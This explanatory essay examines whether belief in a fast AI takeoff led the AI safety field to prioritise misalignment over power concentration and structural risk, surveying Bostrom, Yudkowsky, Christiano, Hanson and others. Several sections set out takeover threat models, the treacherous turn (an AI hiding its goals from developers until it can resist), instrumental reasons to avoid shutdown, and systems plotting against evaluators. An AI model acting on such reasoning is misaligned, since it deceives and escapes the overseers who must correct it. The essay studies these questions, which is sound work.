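# Did belief in a fast AI takeoff cause AI safety to put misalignment first?

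## What does the explanation claim?

AI safety is a research field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. It took shape from the early 2000s around writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For much of the field's history, the danger it worked on most was that a very capable system would act on goals nobody meant it to have. It worked less on the dangers that a government or company might use obedient AI to seize power, that states might race each other into war, or that people might gradually lose their say in the economy and politics even if no AI system disobeyed them.

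Early writers had noticed these other dangers. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, listed arms races and the possibility that a state, an elite group or an individual would use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. The puzzle is why so little research followed. Twenty years later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, still wrote that two scenarios had motivated most work on existential risk from AI: deliberate misuse by humans, and a sudden bid for power by a misaligned system. By then, scenarios in which humans lose control gradually were gaining attention. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes them as a new class and contrasts them with the abrupt takeovers in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work.

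One explanation for both AI safety's early emphasis on misalignment and its later turn to other dangers is that researchers changed their minds about how fast AI would take off. If the first researchers expected one AI system to pull far ahead of everyone else within days, they had reason to care about that system's goals and little reason to study anything else. On this account, researchers began to notice the dangers they had neglected once they stopped expecting this. The explanation combines several claims that need to be tested separately. Its terms need to be defined first, because people in the field use the same words for different things.

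### The dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a system whose confident answers hold up under human scrutiny even though the system, in some sense, knows they are wrong. The paper distinguishes misalignment from misuse, as when a hacker has an AI system help attack critical infrastructure, and from mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Misalignment-first priorities give most research effort to misalignment, ahead of human misuse, concentrated power, war or competitive pressure. An institute with nine people working on how to give AI systems the right goals and one working on arms races would have such priorities.

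Structural risk is danger that comes from incentives and relations among actors, rather than from one actor's mistake or malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on a war that few of them had wanted, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. To identify structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have lowered the risk much, and they treat the cause as structural if it would not.

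The boundary between accidents and structural risks is not sharp, however. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death can therefore be described as either an accident or a structural failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats "structural" as a way of looking at risks rather than a fixed list of them, so any count of research on structural risk depends partly on who classifies it.

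Power concentration means that a small group of humans gains largely unchecked power with the help of AI. A head of state might, for instance, replace soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order, with AI systems that never would. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could also let the humans in control of AI do so. Unlike a misaligned takeover, in which the system disobeys, a human power grab may need a system that obeys perfectly. This is why the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* begins by supposing that researchers have solved the alignment problem. Some standard definitions also leave out this danger. Shah and colleagues, for example, count as misuse only what a user does against the developer's intent, which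 excludes a developer who takes power for himself.

Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a coordinated takeover. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that relies on taxes from AI companies' profits and so has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Gradual disempowerment may end with no humans in charge, unlike power concentration, which leaves a few.

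### The vocabulary of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff is short and a slow one is long, but authors differ widely over what counts as short. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) compares their definitions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the rate of recent decades. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could therefore be over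 in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

Continuity is a separate matter, since it concerns the shape of progress and not its length. A discontinuous takeoff contains a sudden jump far above the earlier trend. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied such jumps in the history of technology, measures their size in years of past progress. If a test score has climbed two points a year and one new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. A continuous takeoff has no such jump, yet it can still be very fast. Suppose capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on. The intervals add up to

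1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years,

so a perfectly smooth curve would pass every finite level before the two years were out. No real process could keep this up, but the sum shows why smooth does not imply slow. Shah and colleagues rely on approximate continuity in their safety planning and expressly decline to assume any limit on the pace in calendar time.

Many people have nonetheless used "slow" to mean "continuous". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that this has wasted a great deal of time in argument. It adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would already be speeding up its own development. The confusion matters a good deal to the explanation because a researcher who no longer expects sudden jumps may still expect a takeoff of one year.

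In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems are improving AI. For example, a company might use AI systems to do its research, use the results to build more efficient systems, and then have those systems do the research. The definition also covers a loop that spans several laboratories.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. A state might have one if its AI designed weapons and defences that no coalition could match. The result would be a unipolar world, with a single dominant power. Bostrom calls such an order a singleton, meaning one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A multipolar world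 has several powers, and Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over. An example would be three states and a dozen companies with AI systems of similar strength, trading with and threatening one another.

### Three claims in one

The logical claim is that if takeoff is fast, research should go first to getting an AI system's goals right. Suppose one system quickly gains a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals have no time to catch up, governments have no time to legislate, and markets exert no pressure on a system that no longer needs them. From then on, the system's goals largely determine the outcome, structural forces hardly matter, and nobody can correct the goals if they are bad. This argument could fail in two ways that it doesn't address. First, it assumes that the advantage belongs to the system and not to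 the people who direct it. If the system obeys them, a quick victory would concentrate power in their hands. Second, it describes only the world after the lead has opened up. Before that, competition may well decide who builds the winning system and how carefully they build it.

The historical claim is that early researchers put misalignment first because they believed in this kind of takeoff. For this to be true, they must have held the belief, and it must have caused them to put misalignment first. A researcher might have expected a fast takeoff but chosen misalignment for another reason, such as that nobody else was working on it. Some early questions did not depend on takeoff speed at all, such as how a system that rewrites its own code could keep its values stable. The belief also did not have to be confident. With human survival at stake, someone might have thought a one in ten chance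 of a sudden jump was enough reason to put misalignment first. Such a person might keep working on the same things even if their probability fell from 50 to 20 per cent, which makes the influence of the belief harder to detect.

The claim about change is that insiders who moved toward continuous takeoff after 2018 produced the turn to multipolar and gradual stories. An insider is a person with a documented record of work on AI risk before 2018, and a newcomer is one who began in 2018 or later. Someone who published on AI risk in 2014 is an insider even if their best-known paper came out in 2025. The dividing year, 2018, is when Christiano published the definition of slow takeoff given above. To confirm the claim, we would need to find insiders who held the older view, dropped it, and wrote the new stories as a result. The economist Robin Hanson is an insider, but he had no such belief to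 give up, since he argued against Yudkowsky's sudden, single-system takeoff in their debates well before 2018.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The logic might be sound even if no early researcher relied on it. Unsound logic could still have set the research agenda if early researchers relied on it. And even if the logic is sound and early researchers did rely on it, newcomers might have written all of the later stories.

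### The composition explanation

The composition explanation is a rival account based on who was in the field, not on beliefs about takeoff. According to it, the founders' backgrounds set the field's priorities, and those priorities changed because new kinds of people joined.

Much of this explanation draws on the work of scholars of the field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes a heavy influence from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a single community with shared values and methods, founded on effective altruism, the study of existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future has great moral weight). *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up a harsher version, Timnit Gebru and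 Émile Torres's argument that the field's roots lie in a bundle of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, with ties to the eugenics tradition. The post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* uses the term "founder effect", which in biology describes how a small founding group passes its traits on to a later population, but applies it more narrowly to the community's focus on elites with similar motivations.

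These accounts describe where the founders came from. They explain misalignment-first priorities only if training also shapes what people see as the problem. Someone schooled in computing and the theory of rational choice may think first of one agent with a badly chosen goal, while a scholar of international relations may think first of an arms race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe lend this assumption some support by calling for social scientists and historians to join the discussion, because many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody intended. If such people joined and brought their concerns with them, the field's priorities could shift without anyone changing their mind.

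The composition explanation, however, requires new kinds of people, not just more people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company. This student arrived after the founders but may well have adopted their entire outlook. Testing the explanation therefore requires knowing something about what people did before they arrived, as well as when they came.

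The two explanations lead to different expectations on three points.

| | Takeoff explanation | Composition explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the new stories? | Mostly insiders who had once expected a sudden, single-system takeoff | Mostly newcomers, especially those with training unlike the founders' |
| Did beliefs change first? | Yes: authors moved toward continuous takeoff, then wrote, and give the change as a reason | No change needed: authors arrived with their concerns, or regard takeoff as beside the point |
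| Do individual takeoff beliefs track individual priorities? | Yes, even among people with similar backgrounds and dates of entry | Weakly or not at all, once background and date of entry are taken into account |

The bottom row is qualified because a simple correlation would fit either account. Political scientists might enter the field already expecting gradual change and caring about institutions. A survey that pooled them with the founders' circle would then show a correlation between takeoff beliefs and priorities, even though neither caused the other. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already cared about institutions favored the idea of gradual takeoff because it suited that concern. Evidence about the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time helps to tell these cases apart.

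Both explanations can be partly true. Belief in a fast takeoff may explain the founders' priorities, while the arrival of newcomers explains most of the later change. Insiders who changed their minds may have made the field more welcoming to political scientists, or newcomers' objections may have changed insiders' minds. One person can also fit both explanations, such as an insider who retrains or starts working with economists.

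Other causes may have mattered as well. The field may have broadened, so that people who had long worried about war or tyranny now count as working on AI safety without having changed their views or their jobs. Misalignment may also have come first because it was more practical for AI companies to work on, since a company can retrain its own model whatever it believes about takeoff. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply.

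## Why would a fast takeoff make one system's goals decisive?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the fullest version of the argument, parts of which Yudkowsky had been making since about 2000. On this account, an AI system that is good at AI research speeds up its own improvement, so the leading project pulls away before its rivals can catch up. Eventually it can dominate the world, and it keeps control by stopping anyone from building a competitor. Its goals then shape the future. Each step depends on the ones before it, and critics have disputed all of them.

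### AI speeds up its own improvement

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at every such activity could design better machines than humans can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea from Good to Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute later turned to the dangers of such systems and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thorstad (2024) lists the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the idea's other defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) replaces the single program that rewrites itself with a population of AI systems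 that together design the next generation.

Neither Bostrom nor MIRI expects this process to stop at the human level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through some two billion cycles in that time. Developers can also copy and edit software, and they can sometimes add computing power by connecting more chips. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, cites AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human player. Go is a favourable case, though, because a program can practise without limit by playing against itself, whereas a system that designs better chips has to wait for a factory to make them.

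Bostrom expresses the speed of the process as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter, whether by the programmers, the outside world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the same fifty engineers improve the system half as much this year as they did last year, its recalcitrance has doubled.

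With constant effort from humans and constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows in a straight line. This changes once the system does most of the work on itself, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, because every gain in intelligence then adds to the effort. Growth is exponential if the ratio rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, and faster than exponential if the ratio rises more steeply. Suppose that all the effort comes from the system, that this effort is proportional to its intelligence, and that its starting pace, if it never changed, would double its intelligence in a year. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance alone:

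| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance … | Growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | faster than exponential, infinite after 1 year | just under 1 year |
| stays constant | exponential | 7 years |
| rises as the tenth root of intelligence | tenth power of time | 10 years |
| rises as the square root of intelligence | square of time | 61 years |
| rises in proportion | straight line | 999 years |

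In Bostrom's illustration, human effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as the system grows. Once the system passes the crossover, its own contribution adds to the human effort and cuts the next doubling to 7.5 months. Capability reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover, though he grants that physical limits would stop the growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round of research, training and testing takes at least a month, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

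Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives the straight-line case and rejects Bostrom's scenario. He argues that the probability of an explosion may be negligible, though he grants that his case is not decisive. He writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, but *Superintelligence* discusses it and says that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance rose slightly. The tenth-root row in the table supports Bostrom, since a slight rise adds only three years to the exponential case. Benthall's better argument concerns prediction, which most other skills rely on. A system that rewrites its own code can make its calculations faster or more accurate, but only up to the limits of its hardware and of perfect calculation. After that it needs better hardware or data from the outside world. This would slow a program that was cut off from that world. But Benthall does not show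 how far a human-level system would be from those limits, and a system with money could buy hardware and collect data.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, partly because a new system could draw on resources that nobody had yet used. It might run on thousands of times more computers, or read the Library of Congress within weeks. In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, asked why developers would leave such easy improvements unused on the way to human-level AI. The way language models are trained supports her doubt in the case of reading. As Burden et al. describe, developers begin by training these models on a very large body of text, so the reading happens at the start of development.

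Grace mainly doubted that a project would soon reach the crossover. She imagined Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the company's next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply most of its own inputs before the feedback speeds it up much. An AI that does the work of AI researchers would supply far more than a search engine does, but Grace thought Bostrom had given no figures to show that this would be enough.

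Robin Hanson had raised a similar objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. People have always used tools to make better tools, and the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had proposed a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Hanson asked why the argument for an explosion did not apply there too. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the human brain unchanged, and the brain still did the hardest work. An AI that redesigned its own mind would be improving the designer itself. This is a good reason to expect stronger feedback than earlier tools produced, but it does not establish how strong that feedback would be.

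### The leader pulls away

Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century to see how far ahead a leading AI project might be. The gap between the first country and the second ranged from about one month, for putting a human in space, to about 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States. If the gaps between AI projects are similar and a takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second begins. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects would be in takeoff at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if a takeoff lasts months or years.

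A simple formula shows why speed matters so much. If every project's capability doubles in time T, and the leader is ahead by time L, the leader is

2^(L/T)

times as capable as its closest rival. Take a lead of six months. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable, which might be hard to notice. If it doubles every six months, the ratio is 2, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, drew the military conclusion. A rival that is only a few months behind may be many technological generations behind, and a gap of that size is much more likely than a single generation to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power.

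The ratio stays constant in this formula, but it would grow if doubling times were shrinking. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which a project reaches the crossover after nine months and superintelligence three months later. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. So a decisive lead may not require a takeoff that lasts only days. In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a slow takeoff could produce one.

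The formula assumes that each project improves independently, but followers also copy the leader. If spies, publications or departing employees bring the follower everything the leader knew a month ago, the effective lead can never exceed a month, and with monthly doubling the ratio drops from 64 to 2. Bostrom replies that copying gets harder as the gap grows, because the leader may have moved on to methods that its rivals' equipment cannot run. A leader could also guard its secrets better if an AI did the work, since the parts of an AI system need not have private interests and no competitor could hire them away. This is plausible once the lead is large, but a project has to build that lead while humans who can change jobs still do much of the work.

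Rival projects also share inputs, such as chips, published research and skilled workers. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. Hanson's case against Yudkowsky rests largely on this dependence. He found it implausible that a single project would quickly match the capacity of the entire world, but he did not object to fast growth as such. In one of his own economic models, computers run emulations of human brains that can do human jobs, and the world economy as a whole doubles within months.

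Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related criticism in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. The classic scenarios often involve a massive jump in one system's abilities, as if a human-level mind appeared in a box in a world otherwise like ours. Garfinkel thought it likelier that AI would take over human tasks a few at a time. By the time one system could do everything a person can, the world would already contain many others that outperformed people at most things. The new system would have to outdo those others, and its advantage over unaided humans would matter much less. Garfinkel says nobody has given good enough reasons to expect a jump, considering the money and careers that people had committed on the strength of the argument, though he does not claim to have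 ruled one out.

### The lead becomes world domination

A highly capable AI would not necessarily have the power to impose its goals. In an early essay quoted by Burden et al., Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He based this on how fast it could improve itself. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* disputes the conclusion but agrees that it depends on speed, because existing institutions would have no time to restrain the system if takeoff lasted hours or days. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that superintelligence need not bring a decisive advantage and that a small lead usually isn't enough, though a scientific breakthrough made by only one side could be decisive.

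In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, Paul Christiano, who later became known for expecting a gradual takeoff, gave rough figures for how large the lead would have to be. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. Another commenter replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could defeat a few crucial armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought theft was a poor strategy for a newcomer, since governments would be more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company would be to rob the world unpunished. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

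The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bostrom suggests that the United States may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage. It could have threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atomic bombs might not have defeated it. The United States did not try to rule the world, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the things that hold humans back would not hold back an AI. People seldom stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued only the expected outcome might.

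*My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses the same history to argue that a three-month lead in superintelligence could be decisive. The leader would have a strong incentive to use its advantage at once, perhaps to bring about a bloodless regime change. But the side in second place would have an equally strong incentive to act first, for instance by bombing the leader's data centres. So rivals who see a takeoff coming might stop the leader before its lead becomes decisive. Surprise matters as much here as in Christiano's answer. Bostrom expected governments to take over any project they believed was close to takeoff, provided they noticed it.

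Barnett, who compared the competing definitions of takeoff, doubts that a violent takeover is likely. One of his reasons is that a single actor rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total, even though wealth is unevenly distributed among people, as are power among states and revenue among firms. He therefore expects AI systems to face others of comparable strength. Some people answer that the systems would combine against humanity. Barnett replies that they would differ in their training and goals, and that their ability to coordinate would increase gradually, so humans could watch it happen. A critic proposed a comparison with the distribution of power among biological species, where one species does dominate. Barnett's conclusion depends largely on which comparison fits AI. He relies on arguments by Christiano, Grace and Hanson against a fast takeoff to address the possibility that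 one AI improves itself until it outclasses everything else. If those arguments are wrong, his statistics give little reason to expect that such an AI would face rivals of comparable strength.

Barnett's other objection would apply even after a fast takeoff. An AI that could conquer the world might still do better to trade with it. War destroys resources, and the attacker may lose. And if humans are too weak to threaten the AI, it gains little by defeating them. His critics answered that the losses from a war on Earth would be trivial to a system that could go on to use the resources of space. They added that even weak humans could threaten it indirectly by building a rival AI. A system that expected its advantage to be temporary would also have reason to use it quickly. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent. The benefits of trade give a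 strong system a reason for restraint, but that reason weakens as its lead grows, because conquest would destroy fewer resources and be less likely to fail.

A disaster also does not require complete world domination. An AI could launch an attack that destroyed both civilization and itself. It would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, and its goals would not shape the future, but humanity would be no better off than if the AI had taken over. Misaligned AI could therefore be extremely dangerous even if the argument about a single winner failed.

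### The winner's goals shape the future

Bostrom argues that if one system wins, it could make its lead permanent by disabling competing projects and forming a singleton. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise suggests that the first mover's advantage might last for years, or indefinitely. In *Superintelligence 8*, Grace summarises Bostrom's claim that a patient singleton with no opponents and abilities no greater than humanity's could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom estimates that the resources there could support the equivalent of at least 10^58 human lives. This figure helps explain why someone who accepted the earlier steps would give so much weight to the winner's goals.

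Bostrom also argued that those goals could be almost anything. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a highly intelligent system's only goal might be to make paperclips. He combined this with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both benefit from more computers, and both would have reason to avoid being switched off by humans.

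Garfinkel argues that we cannot infer what developers are likely to build from what is possible. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because their makers want them shut. To predict an AI's goals, we would need to look at the process that produces it, not just count the possible goals. He also notes that machine learning can already instil behaviour that nobody knows how to specify exactly, such as recognising a face. MIRI replies that training only selects for behaviour that looks right to the developers, and that a system can pass an ethics test without sharing the values the test measures. The aeroplane analogy relies on engineers being able to see whether a window is open, and they cannot yet inspect a system's goals as easily.

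Some people who expect an intelligence explosion still reject the conclusion that everything depends on the winner's goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against a common "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails to align AI and loses power for good, or succeeds and uses AI to solve its other problems. The paper predicts that AI will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, and calls for preparing for other problems as well as alignment. A fast takeoff makes the winner's goals decisive only if there is a single winner and nothing does lasting damage along the way.

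### Getting it right the first time

Bostrom warns that developers who test a system for bad goals could be misled. A weak system with the wrong goals has reason to cooperate, because its developers can shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason and may begin to act on its real goals. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn* applies the same reasoning to trade, which an agent may prefer only until it can take what it wants by force. If so, peaceful trade with weaker systems would be poor evidence that strong ones will trade too, as Barnett hopes.

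A system could betray its developers without having planned to from the beginning. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and its behaviour seems to improve as it becomes more capable. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is. The developers would have seen its behaviour improve over a long period and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

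A jump in capability makes a treacherous turn harder to catch. If progress is gradual, developers will work with many systems of intermediate strength. Some of these may lie unconvincingly, or try to escape control too soon and fail, which would reveal the problem while humans can still fix it. After a jump, the last system the developers tested may have been too weak to gain anything by rebelling, while the next one is strong enough to succeed. A treacherous turn could also happen without a jump, but only if every earlier system with bad goals had kept them hidden.

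A jump would also take away the chance to learn from failure. Suppose each attempt to give an AI the right goals has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Developers who can recognise and correct their failures have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts, but that falls to 50 per cent if a failed first attempt produces an AI that takes over the world. Engineers rarely get complicated things right on the first attempt, so someone who expected a sudden takeoff had a strong reason to start working on AI goals many years in advance.

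Garfinkel thinks smooth progress would make this problem much easier. Fairly capable systems would fail in small ways before any system could fail catastrophically, and people should have noticed any fundamental flaw by the time advanced AI had spread through the economy. He admits that noticing a problem does not guarantee a solution, as climate change shows, but he argues that people are still much better off having seen that change happen gradually than if the climate had changed overnight.

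MIRI is less hopeful about such warnings. The first systems to plot against their evaluators have done so clumsily, and MIRI complains that some observers have therefore dismissed the behaviour as harmless. MIRI also expects that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". This part of its argument does not strictly require a fast takeoff. Even a gradual one could produce a first system strong enough to resist correction, and experience with weaker systems would help only if they had similar problems.

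## Why fear a misaligned AI more than the people who control AI?

If one actor gains a decisive lead, that actor's goals matter enormously. When the winning system obeys people, that actor is a company head or a head of state. The argument about lead times applies equally to these people and to a misaligned AI, so someone who expects one actor to dominate still needs another reason to study misaligned AI before studying would-be dictators.

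A small calculation shows what kind of reason would be enough. Suppose one project is certain to win, and let p be the probability that its developers can steer the system they build. If they can't, count the future as worth 0. If they can, its value depends on the people in charge. Call the average value h, where 1 is the best possible future. The expected value of the future is then

p × h

Raising p by one percentage point adds h/100, and raising h by one point adds p/100, so if both are equally hard to raise, misalignment should come first when p is smaller than h. If h is 50 per cent, for example, raising p by a point adds ten times as much as raising h by a point when p is 5 per cent, but only a little over half as much when p is 90 per cent. Takeoff speed matters here only if it changes p or h, for example by leaving developers less time to correct a system. If the likely rulers would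 be worse than a misaligned takeover, h is negative, and making AI easier to steer does harm.

### The missing premises

People have given three reasons to fear a misaligned AI more than the people who control AI: nobody can reliably steer a superintelligence, the people who won control of one would rule tolerably well, and who rules won't matter until researchers solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, hold that nobody can steer a superintelligence with present methods. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes the central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise gives loss of control as the default outcome. If this is right, p in the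 calculation is close to zero. A democracy, a dictatorship and a charity would all get the same result, so there would be no point in helping the best of them build it first.

That would be enough to put misalignment first, but a review in Lawfare, a law and national security outlet, argues that the book does not establish it. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. How hard alignment is largely determines p, so a reader who thinks it is merely difficult could accept the rest of the book and still worry more about who owns the system.

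Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky assumed that the people who won control of a superintelligence would rule well. Bostrom warned in 2005 that technological leads could be abused, and in *Superintelligence* he proposed that people develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One of his stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. Both men looked for a goal that would make the AI serve everyone. However, *Alignment to Evil*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an organisation able to align a superintelligence can also choose its goal, so a good outcome depends on the organisation's commitment to the common good.

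A weaker version of the premise is only that human rulers would be better than a misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons for hope in its profile of extreme power concentration. AI might produce so much wealth that even people with no political power would live better than the richest do today. A ruler who was certain to stay in power would also have no rational need to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons very persuasive. It notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, and that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death. Still, someone who thinks p is 5 per cent can put misalignment first without thinking well of dictators, because h only has to exceed 5 per cent.

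Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the case for solving alignment first in a 2018 email: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." This is true of the outcomes, but it doesn't mean that research on who controls AI should wait until alignment is solved. In a fast takeoff, the people steering an AI system might become impossible to remove soon after they learned to steer it. Company charters, military command rules and constitutions take years to change, so anyone who expected a fast takeoff would have to prepare them while others were still working on alignment. Belief in a fast takeoff is therefore also a reason to study human power early, although it supposedly made human power a secondary concern.

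Bostrom also concentrated on alignment because the problem was new. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished the risk that developers act against their sponsor's interests from the risk that an AI acts against the interests of the project that built it. Economists and political theorists had long studied the first, and familiar management techniques applied to it, whereas controlling a superintelligence would need new methods. This is a sensible reason for a small field to specialise, and it doesn't depend on takeoff speed. But neither risk covers the danger to the public when a sponsor gets exactly what it asked for. Older safeguards against tyranny may also fail once AI replaces the people who could refuse an order.

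### The founders of OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015. That month, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) connected takeoff with priorities as the takeoff explanation predicts. The essay described a situation in which people would have to worry about who controlled AI and OpenAI's plan made the most sense. It contrasted this with the "hard takeoff" that Bostrom feared. In its example of a hard takeoff, a system as smart as a cow on 1 January has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February and started building a ring around the sun.

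In their private emails, OpenAI's founders did not separate fear of misaligned AI from fear of the people who control AI so clearly. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the emails on the forum LessWrong, Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had both met Bostrom by the end of 2015. Musk still feared a human rival. In 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if the AI company DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

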